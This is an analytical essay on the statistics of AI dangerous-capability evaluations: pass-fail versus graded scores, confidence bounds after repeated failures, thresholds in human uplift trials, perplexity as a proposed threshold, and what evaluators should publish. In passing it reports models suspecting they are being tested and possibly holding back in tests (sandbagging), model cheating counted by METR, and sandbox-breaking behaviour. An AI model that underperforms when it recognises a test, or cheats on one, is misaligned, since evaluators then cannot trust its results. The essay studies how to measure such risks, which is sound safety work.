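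### The case for pass or fail

A pass-fail criterion suits most attacks, since they do their worst damage only if someone completes them. A plan for a weapon that fails at the last step produces no weapon. But some attacks cause damage earlier. For example, an intruder who gets halfway through a company network may already have stolen customer data. A person can also finish what the model started, and a threshold for "significant help" already depends on how much the model helps.

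One verified success also proves that a capability exists, as when evaluators confirm from an agent's log that it took over a simulated network. High partial scores can't prove this. But the proof covers one task under one set of conditions, whereas OpenAI's criterion for Astra requires success across many systems. The success rate also remains very uncertain. One success in ten independent attempts is compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.5% to 39%, using a one-sided 95% bound for each limit.

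The remaining argument for a pass-fail measure is that a fixed criterion is hard to reinterpret after the test. If two completed attacks in ten attempts trigger stronger safeguards, a developer whose model completes two can't avoid those safeguards by giving the last steps more weight. It could still change the task, the token budget or the threshold. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 and said the new version better matches the threat. People can also disagree about what counts as a pass. METR, for example, treated cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol in three different ways. A graded score is just as hard to reinterpret if the evaluators publish the steps, weights and cut-off before the test.

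Pass-fail results can also be precise when tasks are numerous and easy to run. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which models looked for 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. If results for different vulnerabilities are independent, the 8.3-point difference has a margin of error of about 2.3 points. Partial scores would add little here, but no developer can run that many full attacks on a large network or that many laboratory trials.

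### What ten failures rule out

Failures prove much less than successes. If a model succeeds with probability p in each of n independent attempts, the chance that it fails every time is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model fails all ten independent attempts at a task, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. Evaluators need 29 attempts with no successes to bring the bound below 10%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

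Attackers may also try more often than evaluators did. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

A model that succeeds on 26% of attempts has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. The same model would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so ten failures don't exclude it.

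The 64% figure assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but an average of 5% can also come from tasks with very different success rates. The table compares an attacker who makes 20 attempts at one randomly chosen task with one who tries 20 randomly chosen tasks once each.

| How the 5% average arises | At least one success in 20 attempts at one task | At least one success across 20 tasks |
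|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 5% chance | 64% | 64% |
| One task in ten has a 50% chance, the rest none | 10% | 64% |
| One task in twenty always succeeds, the rest never | 5% | 64% |

If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts on average, the independent-attempts formula gives it a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Differences in success rate between tasks can only lower the average chance for 20 attempts at a single task. They don't reduce the risk from an attacker who is content to succeed against any one of 20 companies, and an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than 64%. Evaluators therefore shouldn't use the formula without results for each task.

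The same problem affects the 26% bound. If a model either always succeeds or always fails at a given task, ten failures at one task provide no more information than one failure. The upper bound on the share of similar tasks that the model can do is then 95%. One failure on each of ten randomly chosen tasks would give the 26% bound, even if the tasks differ. Evaluators who want to make a claim about a class of tasks should therefore spread their attempts over many tasks in that class.

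Giving a model more attempts doesn't help if it behaves differently in tests. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and that Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. If a model holds back when it recognises a test, its failures are weak evidence about what it could do, though a verified success would still show that it can do the task.

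### Warning before the first success

Graded measures can show progress while the pass rate is still zero. On AISI's larger cyber range, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of 32 steps without finishing once. A record of completions alone would have given no warning before the first model finished about two months later.

Developers can also get a warning from pass rates on easier tasks. OpenAI reported that its models' score on hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). It then began planning as though each new model could reach the High level. Measuring partial progress is most useful when evaluators have no suitable easier tasks, or when the difficulty lies in combining many steps.

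Neither kind of warning is reliable if the last obstacle differs from the earlier ones. For most intermediate steps in Active Site's biology trial, more people reached the step with AI than without it, but about equally few people in each group completed the core sequence. Conversely, a small improvement could remove the one obstacle that had stopped every attempt. thezvi doubts that Anthropic's expert exercises would detect such a change in advance.

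Graded scores can also show how far a model is from a threshold, but only if the developer has set the threshold on the same scale. Otherwise, readers can see only whether the score has risen. If Anthropic had decided that 20 saved working days would be too many, Mythos 5.2, at 15 days, would be close to the limit, and another increase as large as the last one would exceed it. If the limit were 100 days, the model would be far below it.

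Even when a limit has been set, it is hard to forecast from a model's distance to it. Anthropic's early policy included a safety buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024, the company acknowledged that its evaluations in one area were not designed to establish this buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict buffers confidently. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends a margin of safety because estimates of risk, and of how well safeguards work, are uncertain. This margin has to be larger when evaluators can predict less.

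OpenAI has proposed a much more general graded measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) dates to 30 November 2026, suggests basing shared thresholds on *perplexity*, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

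where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token and N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Evaluators don't have to let the model choose words at random to calculate it, so repeated tests on the same text should give almost identical results.

That stability doesn't make perplexity a good measure of danger. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity even if one is much better at hacking. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the perplexity per token.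 Measuring bits per byte would remove that difference but still miss the gains from reasoning.

### A graded score with a fixed cut-off

Evaluators can combine the graded and pass-fail approaches by measuring a graded quantity, calculating a confidence bound for it, and comparing the bound with a cut-off fixed in advance. Toxicologists do this with the benchmark dose. Two proposals for AI evaluations contain parts of this method, but neither compares a confidence bound with the cut-off.

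Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights tested their proposal with 527 people who had limited or no training in the relevant science. Participants wrote plans for a hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. One group used an unreleased model from the start, another had only public tools, and a third wrote plans without the model and later revised them with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model.

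To count as "material uplift", the increase in at least one score must be statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for multiple comparisons, and must be at least 10% of the scale. Both conditions must hold for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The developer then changed the model's training and its content filter, and in a repeat of the test no score was above the thresholds.

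The rule compares the observed increase with the cut-off and uses the uncertainty only to check that the increase isn't zero. Four invented results on a 100-point scale show the difference. For simplicity, each involves a single comparison.

| Observed increase (95% interval) | Significant and at least 10 points | Lower bound above 10 points | Upper bound above 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (11 to 19) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
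| 12 (2 to 22) | Yes | No | Yes |
| 8 (−4 to 20) | No | No | Yes |
| 7 (5 to 9) | No | No | No |

Gupta and colleagues' rule treats the last two results alike, although the true increase could be 20 points in one and is probably below 10 in the other. If the true increase is exactly 10 points, the observed increase will be below 10 in about half of all studies, however many people take part. A rule based on the upper bound would miss it in only 2.5% of studies.

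The cautious rule causes more false alarms or requires larger studies. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, evaluators need about 85 people per group for a 90% chance of clearing a model that provides no uplift. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, between 35 and 49 people in each weapon category had the model from the start.

Their proposal also includes a test of reliability, which shows that a numerical cut-off can be questionable even when it is based on data. They compared the experts' estimates of success with a cut-off, the share of past plots in which attackers used a weapon. This was 55% for chemical weapons but only 7% for radiological ones (3 of 42 plots). Chemical plans made with the model had an estimated 11% chance of delivering a weapon, which was below the chemical cut-off but would have exceeded the radiological one. The test also covers only plans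 made with the model, so a model could meet the criterion without having helped.

The security company Irregular proposes a different method in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025). Evaluators run several tasks at each level of difficulty and plot the success rate against difficulty. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve falls to a preset rate, such as 10%. Irregular accepts that this single number loses information, but argues that decision-makers often need one.

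The method gives no margin of error, which can be large. In this invented example, evaluators make ten independent attempts at each level.

| Difficulty level | Successes | One-sided 95% lower bound | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 74% | 100% |
| 2 | 8 of 10 | 49% | 96% |
| 3 | 4 of 10 | 15% | 70% |
| 4 | 1 of 10 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 26% |

The observed curve reaches 10% at level 4. The evaluators can be confident that the success rate is at least 10% only up to level 3, and they can't rule out a rate that high at level 5. Fitting a curve to all 50 attempts would narrow this range if the curve has the right shape. If a capability level of 5 would require stronger safeguards, a cautious developer would either introduce them now or run more attempts at that level.

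Developers already reason similarly without calculating a bound. In August 2026, before OpenAI was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with protections meant for a model that can help make known kinds of biological or chemical weapons, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of one kind of risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents had made it less certain. In each case, more uncertainty led to more caution, but outsiders can't tell how much uncertainty would have been enough.

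The choice between a best estimate and an upper bound can determine whether a model is judged to have reached a threshold. thezvi cites an estimate by METR that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. If Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the rate of progress, applied to this figure, the best estimate would be just below it and the upper end well above it. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold, which thezvi disputes. However, METR's estimate was for another internal model, which thezvi considers similar in ability. The threshold also concerns progress in AI capabilities, and Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double that progress.

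### What others need to re-analyse a result

Readers can seldom tell from a published pass rate or average score whether another measure would have changed the decision. To let readers check this, evaluators need to publish the following details.

| Information | What other analysts can do with it |
|---|---|
| Limits on tokens, time, tools and number of attempts, and whether the agent or person knew them | Identify censored attempts and compare models under the same limits |
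| How each unsuccessful attempt ended, including refusals, breakdowns, cheating and exclusions | Count these endings as failures, censor them or leave them out, and compare the results |
| The definition, order and weight of each step, who or what graded it, and when the evaluators fixed these choices | Combine or reweight steps, and look for definitions that favour one model |
| One record per attempt, with the model version, the task, the final score, and the tokens or time used to reach each step | Calculate pass rates, step counts and survival curves, and separate chance from differences between tasks |
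| The cut-off, the confidence level and the date on which the developer chose them | Distinguish a planned decision from one that the developer made after seeing the results |

For trials with people, the records should also include each participant's group and the date anyone left. Companies rarely publish this much. Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier review, STREAM, which found that no developer's model report met all its criteria for reporting chemical and biological evaluations.

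Some details could help an attacker, especially descriptions of the steps in a biological task. Evaluators can replace the names of tasks and steps with codes, and others could still recalculate the results. They can show the full definitions to outside reviewers in confidence. Anthropic already publishes its risk reports with redactions and plans to have independent experts review them.

Records alone aren't enough if outsiders can't reproduce the measurement. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has changed over time, but InfoCom notes that the values come from the company's internal code and that others can't verify them. To use perplexity as a shared threshold, companies would have to agree on a test text that none of their models had seen in training, and let an outside evaluator run the calculation.
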